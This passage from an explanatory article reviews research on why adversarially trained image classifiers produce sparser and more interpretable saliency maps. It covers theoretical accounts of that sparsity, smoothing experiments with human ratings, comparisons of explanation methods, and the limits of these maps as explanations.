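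*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites the off-manifold explanation as a reason for using adversarially trained networks to find realistic changes to an image that would alter a prediction.

### Why the maps are sparse

Maps from networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks also tend to be sparse, with most of the importance on relatively few pixels. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, explained this for linear classifiers. Let a_i be the average of y·x_i, which measures how strongly input value i agrees with the label. When a weight has the same sign as a_i, an average step of adversarial training changes its size roughly in proportion to

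|a_i| − ε

In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, this gives the same values as Goh's formula for robust usefulness. The value is positive for the strong feature, so its weight grows, and negative for each weak feature, so those weights shrink towards zero. The proof applies to weighted averages over groups of inputs during a single training step, not to the final classifier.

Under this rule, a dark pixel in a sparse map may still contain useful evidence about the class. That evidence may just have been too weak relative to the perturbation budget used in training. The map is correct to leave the pixel dark, because the trained classifier doesn't use it.

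In logistic regression, an ℓ1 penalty on the weights made maps almost as sparse as adversarial training did. The penalty worked much less well in convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so sparse weights don't seem to explain sparse maps in deep networks. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, by Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, published in October 2026, points to a penalty on the gradient instead. As with FGSM, an ℓ∞ attack can change a nearly linear function by about ε‖g‖₁, the attack budget times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Training against the attack therefore acts like a penalty on that sum. For example, the gradients (5, 0) and (3, 4) have the same Euclidean length, but with ε = 0.1 the attacker can change the output by 0.5 with the first and 0.7 with the second, so the penalty favours the first, which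 is sparser.

Lunk and colleagues proved a precise version for two classes and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The training set and the hidden layer grow without limit, while the perturbation budget and the weight decay shrink to zero together. A sequence of trained networks then has a subsequence that approaches a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises

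average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ over the data + α · [f]

where [f] measures how large the weights must be to represent f, and α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget. The proof covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the standard one only for certain losses.

Two features of the theorem restrict what it can explain. First, it assumes that data can occur everywhere in the input region, whereas the off-manifold explanation assumes that they lie on a thin surface. Second, it describes a choice among equally good classifiers. If data occur everywhere, the usual logarithmic loss leaves no such choice, because only one score function minimises the expected loss. With that loss, the penalty can make maps sparser only when the budget is above zero, as it is in practice, and the limit of zero budget doesn't describe that case.

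The experiments do find an effect at ordinary budgets. Lunk and colleagues measured it with Hoyer sparsity, which for a gradient g with d entries is

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

A gradient's sparsity score is 0 when all its entries have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. For two-layer networks trained to distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, the gradients averaged about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. Adversarial training raised this to 0.20, and the variant in the theorem raised it to 0.22. A list of 3,072 random numbers from a bell curve scores about 0.21, so the robust networks' gradients were about as sparse as random noise, and the ordinary networks' gradients were less sparse.

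Sparsity also rose with the training budget in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, although few gradient entries were exactly zero. As the theory predicts, training against ℓ2 attacks did not raise Hoyer sparsity. But Srinivas and colleagues found perceptually aligned gradients in networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, so a map can be recognisable without being unusually sparse.

### Smoothing the features and asking people

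*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, a March 2026 study by Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, combined adversarial training with feature-map smoothing. After the network's first block of layers, they blurred each feature map with a Gaussian filter, mixed the blurred maps using learned weights, and added the result to the originals. The table compares gradient maps from three kinds of network. The Gini index measures sparsity, and the faithfulness score measures how quickly accuracy falls as pixels are removed, starting with the brightest in the map.

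| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: faithfulness | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette: clean accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Imagenette: Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Imagenette: faithfulness | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on CIFAR-10 but barely improved their faithfulness scores. On Fashion-MNIST, the faithfulness score fell from 0.22 to 0.21. Smoothing helped most on Imagenette, where it also lowered accuracy by another four points.

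Bhusal and colleagues found mixed results on stability. When they added random noise to the image, adversarial training made the maps steadier, and smoothing made them steadier still. But adversarial training worsened a second measure, the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the logits, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10. Smoothing lowered it only to 2.54. A robust network's logits change less under noise, so this ratio can rise even when the map has become steadier.

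They also showed gradient maps for 20 Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without saying which network had produced each map. The students rated, from 1 to 5, whether each map gave enough information to understand the network's decision. The average ratings were 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 for those with smoothing. When the students chose the most comprehensible of the three maps, 58% picked the smoothed version, 27% the adversarial and 15% the ordinary. Some said that the adversarial maps were sharper but missed structure around the object, as we might expect if adversarial training suppresses weaker evidence.

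The students also rated how much each map made them trust the network's classification. The clearer maps from adversarially trained networks averaged 3.08, compared with 2.02 for maps from ordinary networks, even though the adversarially trained networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on clean images from both datasets. The students only gave ratings and preferences, so the study didn't test whether the maps help people predict when a network will be wrong.

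### Nine explanation methods on twelve networks

In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) asked whether robust networks also have better maps with other explanation methods. They compared nine methods on 12 ImageNet networks: five with ordinary training, five with adversarial training, and two trained on both clean and adversarial images by a method called AdvProp. One test checked whether a map's brightest pixel fell inside a human-drawn box around the object. Another measured how well a box derived from the map overlapped with the human-drawn one.

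Robust networks did better on both tests with the three gradient-based methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP. The other six methods, which included Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE, showed no significant difference. A map that finds the object therefore doesn't require a robust network. Grad-CAM scored 62.3% on the box-overlap test, averaged over the ordinary and adversarially trained networks, while plain gradients scored 47.0%. Both tests also assume that a network recognises an object from the object's own pixels. If a network identifies fish by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water and fail the tests.

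Two further tests are meant to measure faithfulness without that assumption. Deletion blanks out the brightest pixels first and tracks the probability of the predicted class, which should fall quickly. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the brightest pixels first, which should make the probability rise quickly. Robust networks scored better on Deletion and ordinary ones on Insertion, whatever the explanation method. Nourelahi and colleagues attributed this split to confidence. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 89% confidence and a robust one 56%, so the robust network's probabilities were lower throughout both tests. Across networks, average confidence correlated at 0.88 with average Deletion score. We therefore can't use these tests to determine which kind of network has the more faithful maps.

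Adversarial training also reduced accuracy, from 76.2% to 56.3% for ResNet-50 and from 77.1% to 66.1% for DenseNet-161. The AdvProp versions of ResNet-50 kept about 77% accuracy, and their maps located objects better than the ordinary ResNet-50's but not as well as the robust one's.

### A clearer map of a different network

Even a perfectly faithful map of a robust network doesn't explain an ordinary one. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, a robust classifier uses only the strong feature, while the most accurate one relies mainly on the weak ones, so a gradient map that is correct for one classifier is misleading for the other. Among larger models, *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) found consistent structural differences between the attribution maps of CLIP and those of adversarially robust versions of it. A hospital that wanted to justify its diagnoses with maps from a robust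 network would therefore have to use that network, not an ordinary one, to make the diagnoses.

The best evidence that a robust network's saliency maps are faithful to its own decisions comes from datasets where researchers know which pixels matter. On BlockMNIST, the maps of Shah and colleagues' robust networks highlighted the digit and not the irrelevant patch. This is stronger evidence than a map that resembles the object in a photograph, because nobody knows what the network should be using in a photograph. However, the BlockMNIST task was very simple.

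Adversarial training doesn't fully protect robust networks' saliency maps from manipulation. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier to guide image generation, arguing that the classifier's gradients can't be altered arbitrarily because the attack used in training depends on them. That can't be true of logit gradients in general. Adding the same function to every logit, as Srinivas and Fleuret did, can completely change a network's logit map without affecting its robustness. Loss gradients are also vulnerable, because the fine ripple that Srinivas and Fleuret described can change them greatly while barely changing the loss, even under attack.

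The loss of accuracy may be easier to avoid. Lunk and colleagues found that networks trained with small ℓ∞ budgets were about as accurate as ordinary ones and already had sparser gradients. These networks would be less robust than those trained with the usual budget, but that may not matter to someone who wants a clearer map and doesn't expect an attack.
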